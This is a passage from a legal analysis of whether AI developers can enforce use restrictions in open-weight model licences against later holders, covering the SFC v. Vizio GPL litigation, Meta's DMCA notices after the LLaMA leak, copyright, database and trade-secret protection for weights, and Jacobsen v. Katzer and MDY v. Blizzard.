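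Vizio lost again on preemption in Orange County Superior Court, in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Vizio, Inc.* (2023). Judge Sandy Leal followed two federal rulings on the GPL, including *Versata Software v. Ameriprise* (2014). In that case, a software customer that did not own the copyright brought a counterclaim against its supplier under the GPL. The Texas court held that copyright law did not preempt the counterclaim, because the supplier's promise to disclose its source code went beyond what copyright law requires.

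A developer could cite these rulings to defend a pass-on clause, because a promise to hand over a list of banned uses looks like Vizio's promise to hand over source code. Judge Leal also accepted that copyright law preempts contract claims that merely enforce the exclusive right to distribute, so a clause that requires the restrictions to be included with every copy is safer than one that only bans sharing the model. However, hers is a trial court decision and would not bind other judges.

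### The dispute over beneficiaries

Vizio did not dispute that SFC would benefit from the duty to provide source code, or that benefiting recipients was a motivating purpose of the GPL. It argued that companies using the licence would not reasonably expect recipients to sue them, and warned of tens of thousands of lawsuits. SFC relied on the GPL's preamble, which tells distributors to make sure that recipients can get the source code and know their rights. The duty to offer the code to "any third party" also supported SFC's case.

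In December 2023, Judge Leal held that the beneficiary question was open to dispute, but she was sympathetic to SFC. She reasoned that copyright holders would have no economic incentive to enforce the source-code duty, because they would pay for the lawsuit and gain no real benefit. Her order called enforcement by recipients "both essential and necessary" to the licence's aims. DLA Piper treats that as a finding, but she was deciding only whether to end the case in Vizio's favour without a trial.

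SFC had also asked Judge Leal to decide part of the case in its favour. In March 2024, in the Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2024), she ruled that Vizio's preemption defence had no merit but refused to declare that Vizio owed SFC the code. She was now willing to consider evidence she had earlier excluded as hearsay. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, had stated on its website that the power to enforce the licence belongs to copyright holders, and SFC's president had written something similar in 2012. SFC replied that these comments were not in the licence and came long after it, and that a standard licence should mean the same thing for everyone, whether or not they had read the commentary. Judge Leal thought the comments were enough to leave a factual dispute. She also noted that Vizio could satisfy the GPL with a written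 offer, and that SFC had not shown that Vizio failed to make one.

The Foundation's executive director, Zoë Kooyman, later testified that outsiders should be able to enforce the GPL. Her testimony did not settle the matter either, because it contradicted the earlier statements. An AI developer that wants outsiders to be able to enforce its licence would therefore be wise to say so in the licence and check that its website does not contradict it.

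### A direct contract, and the delayed trial

SFC also developed a simpler argument that did not depend on its being a beneficiary. In a menu on one of the televisions, Vizio offered to provide source code on request for a processing fee. In April 2023, SFC's systems administrator asked for the code in a live chat. SFC argued that this request accepted Vizio's offer and formed a contract between them. Vizio (2025) objected that SFC was changing its theory of the case after more than four years, with a trial approaching.

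Judge Leal leaned towards SFC on this point in her *Tentative Rulings* of 4 December 2025. She thought the complaint already covered a direct contract, and that the administrator could accept on SFC's behalf without revealing whom he worked for. She would have rejected the beneficiary claims, partly because SFC was trying to reargue questions it had already lost. The Software Freedom Conservancy cautioned in *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) that such a ruling is not final and only shows how the judge is leaning before the hearing.

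A customer succeeded in an earlier GPL case in France. In 2009, the Paris Court of Appeal held that Edu4, a supplier, had breached its contract with AFPA, a training organisation, over software that included a GPL program. But AFPA had bought directly from Edu4, so it did not need to enforce anyone else's agreement.

Vizio won on a narrower question in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), an Orange County Superior Court order of 23 December. Judge Leal held that version 2 of the GPL does not require Vizio to let people reinstall modified software on its televisions and keep the televisions working. The licence's definition of source code includes "scripts used to control compilation and installation", but she refused to read a wider duty into those words, since the drafters could easily have written one. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance*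 (2026) observes that they later did, in version 3, which expressly requires installation information for certain consumer products. The Software Freedom Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant because it had never claimed that modified televisions must keep working, and it still maintains that Vizio owes buyers the installation scripts.

Judge Leal took the trial scheduled for 12 January 2026 off her calendar a few days before it was due to start (Kühn 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). In February she sent both of SFC's theories to trial. According to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, a note from another law firm, Baker Botts, she found the beneficiary question unsettled and saw factual disputes about when SFC requested the code and who made the request. SFC therefore did not win on the direct contract theory, although the tentative ruling had suggested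 it would.

The new trial date was 10 August 2026. It is unclear whether the trial went ahead then, and no decision appears to have come out by early December. SFC expected a ruling three to six months after the trial ended, so even if the trial was held on time, the ruling might not come until February 2027.

### Rights without duties

Even a complete victory for SFC would not bind later holders of model weights. SFC wants to enforce a promise that it says Vizio made by distributing GPL software. If SFC is a beneficiary of that promise, it can sue Vizio but does not take on Vizio's duties. A beneficiary may have to respect limits in the contract, such as an arbitration clause, but only if it tries to enforce the contract.

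The doctrine could let a developer sue a holder who promised someone else, such as the first downloader, to follow the ban. It cannot help against later holders who never agreed to the ban, even if they knew about it.

The GPL also suits a beneficiary claim unusually well, because its main purpose is to give recipients rights. A licence with use restrictions mostly burdens recipients. Its beneficiaries are the people a misused model might injure, and they may never have held a copy.

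### Whether an injured person could sue

Suppose the first downloader, who clicked to accept the weapons ban, uses the model to design a weapon that injures someone. If the injured person sued for breach of contract, they would not have the developer's difficulty with damages, because they may have medical bills and lost wages.

Under the California test, that person could easily show that the ban would have benefited them, but it would be harder to prove that protecting them was a motivating purpose. *Goonewardene* requires more than knowledge that an outsider will benefit. A developer may have written the ban mainly to protect its own reputation, and the downloader may have accepted it only to get the files. A term that names the people it protects, such as the ban on harming minors in the BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences, is better evidence of purpose than a general ban on illegal use.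 It might also help a child show that they belong to a protected class under the English Act.

The parties' reasonable expectations are a further obstacle. Someone who downloads a free model would probably be surprised to learn they had agreed to let any injured stranger sue them for breach of contract. The Stable Diffusion preamble also points to enforcement by the licensor, and is stronger evidence against letting outsiders sue than the Free Software Foundation's web page because it is in the licence itself. On Judge Leal's 2023 reasoning, the injured person should be able to sue because the developer has little incentive to do so. Even so, with the current wording, the injured person's claim would probably fail, and at best would reach a trial on what the parties expected.

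A developer who wanted to give injured people this right would have to write it into the licence. The clause should identify who may sue, perhaps anyone physically injured by a use that breaks the weapons ban, and say that they can enforce the ban directly. It should also settle whether the developer can waive a breach without their consent. For the right to apply against later holders, the pass-on clause would have to require each holder to include it in the next agreement.

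Such a clause might drive away legitimate users, especially if it covered every banned use. The BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences forbid some uses that have the effect of discriminating, even if the user did not intend to discriminate. A company using either model could then face contract claims from many people it had never dealt with. A developer could let people sue only over a few serious harms, but victims of those harms can often sue in tort already. A contract claim would help victims more where the banned use is otherwise lawful, or where a tort claim would require proof of carelessness. For example, a patient injured by bad medical advice from a company's chatbot might only need to prove that the licence banned medical advice and that the advice caused the injury.

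None of this would give the injured person a contract claim against a holder who designed the weapon without notice of the ban. The injured person might instead sue the first downloader for reposting the weights without the ban. They would then have to prove that the holder would have obeyed the ban had it been included, which is hard to believe of someone willing to build a weapon.

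## Meta's takedown notices after the LLaMA leak, and whether weights have copyright

A copyright in the weights would let a developer sue even a later holder who never agreed to its terms. Meta relied on copyright in March 2023, after its language model LLaMA leaked, but the dispute never reached a court.

### The leak and the notice to GitHub

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers in universities, government, nonprofits and industry. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided each request individually. A week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. Meta did not deny the leak and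 told VICE that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

People who downloaded the torrent had not applied for access or accepted a licence, but some of them knew the terms. Shawn Presser, a programmer known as shawwn on GitHub, posted a faster way to get the files. His instructions mentioned the non-commercial licence and warned that anyone who started charging money should expect to hear from Facebook's lawyers. In the terms of the running example, Presser was a holder with notice, as was anyone who read his instructions in full.

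Some people with a better claim to their copies behaved very differently from one another. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega, who said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately, turned it into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca, then withheld the weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

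An archived copy of Presser's repository, *llama-dl* (posted under the username shawwn), has only two files, a page of instructions and a short script that had come with the torrent. LLaMA's weights were stored elsewhere, and the script downloaded them in four sizes, 219 gigabytes in all. At first it used a private link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had accidentally left it in the torrent. Meta closed the link within hours, so Presser copied the weights to storage at Cloudflare and pointed the script there.

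Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, named LLaMA as the protected work and llama-dl as the place of infringement. The contractor that signed it for Meta added that all or most of the repository's *forks*, the copies made by other GitHub users, infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, including Presser's. These repositories were built around a download script, and the notice did not reach the weights that Presser had stored outside GitHub.

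Meta sent other notices. In an earlier one reported by VICE, it called a user's upload an unauthorised distribution of the model. Users had put LLaMA itself on GitHub and Hugging Face. Henderson and Lemley write that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the takedown requests.

### Why a takedown is not a ruling

The notices relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American statute. It protects a website from liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, the site promptly removes material after a proper notice. The sender need not have registered the work, and no official checks whether copyright protects it. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the company does little more than check whether a notice meets the minimum requirements.

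A user who disputes a takedown can send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury, giving a name and address and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has sued. The llama-dl dispute followed that course. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising reporting by Business Insider, says the user argued that the content did not qualify for copyright, GitHub restored it, and Meta apparently took no further legal action.

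Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA, not in the llama-dl script, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns complainants that data and web addresses are generally not copyrightable. In a lawsuit over the script, Meta would therefore also have had to argue that Presser was helping other people to copy the model. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the US Supreme Court held that someone who distributes a tool in order to promote infringement can be liable when its users infringe. Such a claim against Presser would fail if LLaMA's weights had no copyright, because the script's users would not have infringed by copying them.

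Takedown notices can still be worth sending. One letter reached 403 repositories without any proof of copyright, and an anonymous reposter may prefer to lose a page rather than give a real name and accept a court's jurisdiction to contest the notice. The sender takes little risk if it honestly believes it owns the copyright, because the DMCA penalises only knowing misrepresentation. Meta has continued to send legal notices about its models, including one in 2026 to the Heretic project over altered versions of Llama, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

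A DMCA notice needs a host to receive it, so it cannot remove the copy on a holder's own computer or stop a torrent. The developer must also allege copying or distribution in the notice, so it does not help against someone who has a permitted copy and uses it for weapons work. To stop that use, the developer would have to sue, and if the work is American, the developer would first have to apply to the Copyright Office for registration and wait for a decision.

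### Human authorship

American copyright protects "original works of authorship", and courts have read this to require a human author. In the leading case on AI, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture for which Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named a machine he built as the only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it.

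*Thaler* does not decide whether weights have copyright. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the court did not consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. A developer would name its engineers as the authors from the start. *Copyrightability and Scope of Protection for AI-Assisted Works* (Skaist, 2026) quotes the court's observation that the Office does register works by people who use AI.

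The Copyright Office asks whether a person had creative control over the work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. Its March 2023 guidance compares someone who types a prompt to a customer instructing a commissioned artist. In a 2025 report, the Office rejected the argument that refining a prompt many times makes the user an author. It regarded that argument as a claim to be rewarded for effort, as the law firm Neal & Leroy explains in *Taking a Closer Look*. Applicants can register a work that contains AI-generated material if they exclude that material from the claim, and Wolters Kluwer's *Originality in the Age of AI* reports that the Office has registered hundreds of works this way.

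*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a suit in federal court in Colorado, challenges the Copyright Office's view of prompting. Jason Allen made a prize-winning picture with the image generator Midjourney and told the Office he had used at least 624 prompts. If he wins, a developer could argue that repeatedly steering an automated training process is authorship too. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

Henderson and Lemley think the Office's reasoning about prompts applies equally to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an algorithm sets billions of numbers, and no one decides what any particular number should be. In their example, researchers train a model to express a political viewpoint by collecting text that expresses it and updating the weights until the answers tend to match. Henderson and Lemley consider this at least as remote from the finished product as writing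 a prompt. They accept that developers can sometimes edit a specific behaviour quite precisely, but say that training produces most of the rest automatically.

### Function and the comparison with object code

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes from copyright any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" contained in a work, even if the work has a human author. Henderson and Lemley regard weights as functional in this sense because the weights are, in effect, the procedure that turns an input into an output. They cite *Computer Associates v. Altai* (Second Circuit, 1992), which denied protection to parts of a program that are necessarily incidental to its function.

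A developer could reply that the defendants in such cases usually copied one functional element, such as an interface, and wrote the rest themselves, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the entire file. The developer would rely on *Apple v. Franklin* (Third Circuit, 1983), in which Franklin had copied Apple's operating system for use in a compatible computer. The court held that copyright protects *object code*, the string of ones and zeros that a machine runs. It follows that weights do not lose protection merely because people cannot read them.

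Henderson and Lemley answer that programmers write expressive source code, which a program called a compiler translates into object code. Copyright in the object code comes from that human text, and weights have no such text behind them. The developer might point to the training code, which engineers write, but the comparison is weak. A compiler translates the programmer's instructions into another form, while training code sets out a method of searching for numbers that work, and those numbers come mostly from the data.

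A related doctrine, *merger*, denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a blog post about European law, treats this as the hardest obstacle because each weight is a simple instruction that only a number can express. That argument seems too broad, since it would also rule out object code, which copyright can protect. A model's function also doesn't dictate its particular weights, since engineers can train the same design twice from different random starting points and get two models of similar ability with very different weights. This helps the developer with merger but not with authorship, because the differences between the two sets of weights are due to chance.

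### Training data as a compilation

In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a case about telephone directory listings, the Supreme Court held that a work needs at least a small amount of creativity to be original, and that the labour that went into it does not count. The cost of training a model therefore has no bearing on whether its weights are original.

*Feist* also confirmed that someone can own the copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of material without owning the material itself. A developer could argue that its training data is such a compilation and that the weights embody it. Henderson and Lemley doubt both claims. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it with software. Taking everything a program can collect from the internet is not a creative selection. They think copyright would cover, at most, deliberate,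 individual decisions about what to filter out.

The second step is to show that copying the weights copies the compilation. A *derivative work*, such as a translation or a film of a novel, must be substantially similar to the work it comes from. A model does not usually preserve the selection and arrangement of its training data. Some texts affect the model a lot, while later training can erase the effect of others.

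Henderson and Lemley consider a way around this, in which a developer could write some material itself, train the model until it memorises that material, and then claim that anyone who copies the weights copies the developer's own text. They call the idea technically dubious. They expect developers to avoid it in court, because authors and artists who sue AI companies make the same argument about their own works.

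Developers have their strongest copyright claim in the software that runs a model, which human programmers write. This claim gives them little control over the weights, because a later holder can load them with a different program. A developer could adopt a format that only its own program reads, but Henderson and Lemley expect other people to work out the format and write compatible software. They think *Google v. Oracle* (2021) would protect this as fair use. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy part of Java's programming interface so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones.

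### The best case for protection

A developer's best precedent for claiming copyright in model weights may be *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). A company that had copied a portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph only mechanically records what is in front of the camera. The Supreme Court upheld the copyright because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde, chosen his costume and arranged the light. A developer could say that its staff do something similar before a training run. They choose the training data, write some of the examples, describe how the model should respond, and compare trial versions to pick the one they prefer, which is much more than typing a prompt.

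The Wolters Kluwer post accepts that this kind of high-level control could arguably make someone an author. Its main doubt is that the people in control often cannot predict or interpret the result, and it suggests that two prominent scholars, Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo, would probably regard weights as having no author. Skaist lists other scholars who are more willing to recognise authorship in computer-generated works in general. One of them, Robert Denicola, argued in 2016 that the law should recognise a computer's user as the author, so that courts would not have to separate computer-assisted works from computer-generated ones. But an argument about someone who uses a program to make pictures would need some adjustment to apply to a company that trains such a program.

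Henderson and Lemley's point about individual numbers does not fully answer this case, because Sarony did not place the individual grains of silver in his photograph either. A more serious difficulty is that anyone can see Sarony's choices by looking at the portrait, while a developer's choices become visible only through the model's behaviour when someone runs it. If the developer proves that its creative decisions shaped that behaviour, a defendant can reply that behaviour is a method of operation, which Section 102(b) excludes from copyright. *Apple v. Franklin* does not remove this problem, because Apple could point to source code that its programmers had written.

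An American court would probably find that copyright does not protect the weights of a large general-purpose model. A developer would have a better chance with a small model trained mainly on the developer's own writing or drawings, particularly if the model can reproduce them. Even then, copyright would cover only the writing or drawings, and a holder could try to remove them by training the model further.

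The scope of any copyright would also matter, because the later holders in the running example have altered the weights. Skaist proposes that courts disregard whatever an AI system contributed to a work before comparing it with an alleged copy. If a court did this with weights, the developer would have to identify some human contribution that survived the alteration. The developer could reasonably object that a compressed copy of a photograph is still a copy, and a court that had accepted copyright in the original weights would probably agree if the holder had only changed their format. A holder who had fine-tuned the weights would have a stronger argument. Even if the developer won on all these points, it would still have to show that breaking a use restriction infringes the copyright, which depends on whether the restriction is a condition or a covenant.

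### Other people's works inside the weights

Courts have differed on whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. Getty won a limited claim over its trade marks, which Mills (2026) highlights in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*.

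The Munich ruling treats weights as something that can hold a copyrighted work, but this does little to help developers, because the copyright in a song lyric belongs to the songwriter or publisher. They could use it to stop people, including later holders, from copying the model, but they have no particular reason to enforce the developer's ban on weapons work.

Such a ruling could also damage the developer's copyright claim. Under Section 103(a) of the US Copyright Act, copyright does not extend to any part of a work that uses someone else's material unlawfully. Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023), three authors whose books were in LLaMA's training data, made a version of this argument in their *Complaint* against Meta. They cited the takedown notice over the download tool and alleged that Meta had falsely claimed copyright in LLaMA because the models were infringing derivative works.

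That theory had little success. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a similar claim by the novelist Michael Chabon and two other writers, according to Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. He did not hold that Meta owned a copyright in the models. A developer that wants such a copyright must argue carefully. It will normally tell authors that a model retains very little of what went into it, but it would have to tell a later holder that the weights preserve its staff's creative choices.

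### The European database right

The European Union has a separate right for databases that does not depend on creativity. Directive 96/9 gives it to a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The right lasts 15 years and lets the maker prevent others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database. If the right covered weights, a European developer could sue a later holder who had copied them without permission, even if the holder had never seen the licence.

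The weights would first have to count as a database, meaning a collection of independent materials, arranged systematically, that people can access individually. In *Fixtures Marketing v. OPAP* (2004), a case about football fixture lists, the EU's Court of Justice said that the materials must be separable without losing their value. A single weight is easy to find in the file but useless without the others. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, *Freistaat Bayern v. Verlag Esterbauer* (2015) relaxed the test. The court accepted in that case that a topographical map can be a database, and it looked at the value of the extracted information to any third party interested in it. Weights may fail even the relaxed test, because it is hard to think of anyone who would want a few numbers from a language model the way a cyclist might want a few coordinates from a map.

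The investment test is even harder to meet. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), a bookmaker used the racing authority's lists of horses and races. The court held that money spent finding and collecting existing materials counts as investment in obtaining them, but money spent creating materials does not. Training creates the weights, so most of a developer's spending seems not to count.

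The post offers two answers. One is that training collects information, because the weights represent information that already existed in the training data. The other, which draws on work by the German scholar Matthias Leistner, is that training organises raw data and so counts as investment in presenting it. Both readings are possible, but they stretch the directive. The first treats numbers that nobody had before the training run as something the developer found, and the second needs an explanation of how a file that no one can read presents information.

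The right also belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so it would generally exclude American developers such as Meta, though the French company Mistral might qualify for a model it trained. The post suggests that fine-tuned weights would still fall under the original maker's right if they used a substantial part of the original, and that a substantial retraining could start a new 15-year term. A developer might then stay protected for as long as it kept investing in updates to its model.

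### British and Chinese alternatives

UK law avoids the American problem with authorship. Under Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary or artistic work is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it, even if no human created the work itself. A company that collects the data, pays for the computers and starts the training run fits that description well. Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts 50 years.

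The weights must still be an original literary or artistic work. British courts have moved towards the EU's test of originality, under which a work must be the author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could pass that test, and the statute contains no explanation. The rule's future is also uncertain, because the government asked in a consultation that opened in December 2024 whether to abolish it.

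In China, a developer may be able to use unfair-competition law instead of copyright. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the company behind the video app Douyin over a feature that turned users' pictures into cartoons. The court found that a rival camera app had competed unfairly by using a model with closely matching structure and parameters. The ruling shows that a court can protect weights without finding copyright in them, even against a company that is not bound by any agreement with the developer.

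The ruling is less useful for enforcing a ban on using a model to design weapons. Douyin had kept its model for its own product and lost an advantage when a competitor took it. A developer that publishes its weights invites people to copy them, and someone who uses them to design a weapon is not competing with the developer.

### Trade secrecy before and after release

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that never leave a company's servers easily fit this definition. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that trade secret law and copyright are both barely keeping up with weights, and that contract is the last real defence. That seems too pessimistic for weights that a company keeps to itself, since American law lets the company sue a thief or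 anyone who knowingly acquires the stolen files.

Trade secret law is the only body of law discussed so far that distinguishes between a holder with notice and a holder without it, as the running example might suggest. A person who uses a secret knowing that it came from a thief, or from someone who broke a duty of confidence, can be liable without having agreed to anything. Someone who had no reason to know is not liable at first, but a warning can make them liable for later use.

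Meta might have had a trade secret claim in the first days after the leak, if it could show that the researchers it approved had to keep the weights confidential. Presser knew that the private link was meant for someone else, and his instructions acknowledged that using it might be illegal. But the claim would have weakened quickly as copies spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), an industry group tried to stop a man from republishing a program that broke DVD copy protection. A California appeals court overturned a preliminary injunction because the program was already so widely available online that the information in it was probably no longer secret.

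A developer that releases an open-weight model deliberately gives up the secrecy of its weights. Requiring a click-through licence before download does not keep them secret, because anyone can accept it and the usual licence lets them share the files. The developer's unpublished training data or methods may still be secret, but a later holder does not need them to run the model.

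## Jacobsen v. Katzer and what copyright would let a developer enforce

If copyright does protect a developer's weights, despite the doubts about who their author is, the developer could sue people who never agreed to its terms, but only over acts that copyright covers. Jacobsen v. Katzer, a 2008 case about model train software, shows how breaking a free licence can be copyright infringement. A later case about a computer game limits which licence terms have that effect.

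### A free program for model railways

Robert Jacobsen managed JMRI, a group that wrote free software for model railways. Its program DecoderPro let hobbyists program the chips that control model trains. Anyone could download it under the Artistic License, a public licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute a program on certain terms. Matthew Katzer's company sold a rival program. Katzer admitted that the company had copied parts of DecoderPro into its program, Decoder Commander. The copied files lacked the authors' names, JMRI's copyright notices, the reference to the licence and any description of the changes.

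The trial judge in California thought Katzer had, at most, broken a contract. He read the licence as deliberately broad and held that the duty to credit the authors did not limit it. The appeal went to the Federal Circuit, the specialist patent court, because the suit also involved a patent. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), that court held that the terms were conditions, so breaking them could infringe copyright. The licence described its terms as conditions and gave permission to modify and distribute "provided that" the user met them. California courts usually read that phrase as creating a condition.

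The court rejected Katzer's argument that people who give software away have no economic interest for copyright to protect. It said that free release can bring market share, reputation and improvements from strangers, and that the credits led later users back to JMRI's project. It also said that damages for breaking such terms are so speculative that the terms might mean little without an injunction. A developer that gives away its weights could use the court's reasoning.

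### Why copyright needs no agreement

A copyright owner proves infringement by showing ownership and copying, and the defendant may answer that they had a licence. Jacobsen did not have to prove that Katzer had clicked on anything or read the licence file. Chae and colleagues cite the case to support their point that open-source licences do not need a mechanism for users to agree, because they are one-sided grants of permission.

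A later holder without a valid licence therefore has no permission to copy the weights. A reposter cannot give that permission, because nobody can grant more rights than they received. According to Henderson and Lemley, researchers regularly repost models under licences that differ from the originals. If the first downloader in the running example labels the repost "MIT", that does not give the next holder the developer's permission.

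The developer does not need the weapons ban against an unlicensed holder, because downloading the file is already infringement, whatever the holder uses it for. The holder would probably reply that they have a licence directly from the developer, for example under Meta's clause on agreement by use. They might also argue that a developer who invites everyone to download a model has implicitly given everyone permission, though a court is unlikely to imply a permission broader than the written one. If either argument succeeds, the holder is a licensee like the first downloader, and the developer has to show that breaking the ban is infringement.

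### A ban on game bots

Michael Donnelly wrote Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of Blizzard's game World of Warcraft. His company, MDY, sold about 120,000 licences for it. Blizzard's terms of use banned such bots. The trial judge entered judgment against MDY and Donnelly for $6.5 million, partly on the theory that players who used Glider infringed Blizzard's copyright and that MDY was liable for helping them.

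In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected that theory. Nothing in the terms made permission to play depend on avoiding bots, and Delaware law, which governed the terms, treats a doubtful term as a promise rather than a condition. The court also held that breaching even an express condition infringes copyright only if the condition has a connection (a *nexus*) with one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. It borrowed the example of a licence to make one copy of a book without reading the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but making one copy and reading the ending would only breach the contract.

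The judges refused to treat cheating in World of Warcraft as copyright infringement, even though the game must copy itself into the computer's memory to run and a cheating player was arguably making that copy without permission. Otherwise, they reasoned, a software owner could turn any "disfavored conduct" into infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it.

The court did uphold MDY's liability under the DMCA for selling a tool that evaded Warden, the software that kept bots off Blizzard's servers. A developer of open weights has no comparable barrier, because anyone can get the files. Henderson and Lemley report that the Copyright Office does not consider bypassing a model's safeguards, or fine-tuning them away, to be circumvention under that part of the DMCA.

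### Four terms under the two tests

A developer therefore has to show that the wording limits the permission and that the breach involves an exclusive right. A duty to keep the notice is closest to the one in *Jacobsen*. It controls what people may distribute, so a clear "provided that" should be enough. Meta's Llama 4 licence is less clear, because Meta grants permission in one clause and sets out the licensee's duties in others without making the permission depend on them. The same drafting problem arose when Sun Microsystems licensed Microsoft to adapt its Java software. Adaptation is an exclusive right, but a California court treated Microsoft's duty to keep its version compatible as a promise, because Sun had not made the licence conditional on it.

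A duty to *pass on the terms* also concerns distribution. The BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences use "provided that" for this duty, so a repost without the restrictions probably infringes. The developer needs this connection to distribution for a copyright claim, but it also makes a contract claim over this clause more exposed to preemption than one over the weapons ban. Both effects appeared in Jacobsen's case. Goodwin's *Jacobsen v. Katzer district court again denies preliminary injunction* (2009), a law firm's note, reports that after the appeal the trial judge dismissed his contract claim as preempted but let him amend it.

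Whether a developer could use copyright to enforce a ban on training competing models depends on how the competing model is trained. Fine-tuning the developer's weights adapts them, so a well-drafted condition could cover it. Training a separate model on the original's answers copies only those answers, in which the developer probably has no copyright. Running the original model to produce the answers does copy it into memory, but so did playing World of Warcraft with a banned bot, which the Ninth Circuit held was not copyright infringement.

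A ban on *weapons work*, as usually written, fails the second test because designing a weapon is not copying, adapting or distributing the model. Putting "provided that" in front of the ban does not change this. The court in *MDY* left room for one exception, for licensees who fail to pay, because payment is connected to every commercial copyright licence, but that does not help a developer who gives weights away. The ban on weapons work, which matters most for safety, is therefore the hardest of the four terms to enforce against a licensee, even with copyright.

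A developer could try to redraft the ban as a limit on copying, by allowing people to download and modify the weights only for purposes other than weapons work. *LGS Architects v. Concordia Homes* (2006), which the Ninth Circuit cited in *MDY*, gives this approach some support. A builder in that case used architectural plans for a project outside its licence, and the court thought infringement likely. By analogy, a person who fine-tunes a model on weapons data makes an adaptation that the licence never allowed. The argument is much weaker against someone who downloaded the model for ordinary work and later asked it about weapons. The only new copy in that case is the one in memory, and *MDY* is an obstacle to treating that copy as infringement.

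Meta could also end the licence after a breach and sue over any later copying, but it would first have to identify the licensee, and ending the licence would not affect weapons work already done. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite the ban. American copyright law generally does not cover copying done entirely in China, so Meta would need a claim under Chinese law.

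### Whether running a model copies it

After a developer ends a licence, its claim may depend on whether using files already on the holder's drive counts as copying. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), discussed in the treatise Digital Law Online, a repair company loaded MAI's software into memory by switching on its customers' computers. The Ninth Circuit held that this made a copy, because the software stayed in memory long enough for the repairer to read an error log.

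The copyright lawyer William Patry (2005) found the court's discussion surprisingly brief and objected that it confused when a work is stable enough to qualify for protection with when someone has infringed by copying it. Seltzer, in *Content, Sharing, Copyright*, observes that Congress soon reversed the specific result with a new exception but did not settle whether data in memory counts as a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that data held in a buffer for about a second was not a copy. Weights normally stay in memory for as long as the model runs, so they would probably count as a copy under either ruling.

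Section 117(a) of the Copyright Act may give the holder a defence, because it lets the owner of a copy of a computer program make another copy or adaptation as an "essential step" in using the program. The developer would struggle to argue that weights are data and not a program, because its best argument for copyright in them compares them with object code, which is a program.

The holder must also own the copy, which is different from owning the copyright. In *MDY*, the players did not own their copies because Blizzard called the arrangement a licence, restricted transfers, limited use, and could alter the game remotely. In *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit warned that the label "licence" does not settle the question. It called the right to transfer one of the most essential parts of property, and said that whether the user could keep the program permanently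 was also relevant.

Open-weight licences leave it unclear whether a downloader owns their copy. They let people copy the files, alter them and give them to anyone, which suggests ownership, but some also restrict use and require deletion after a breach. If the first downloader does own the copy, running the model would not infringe even after the developer ends the licence. A later holder would have more trouble using this defence, since their copy came from a repost the developer had not allowed. The first-sale doctrine raises the same question of ownership.

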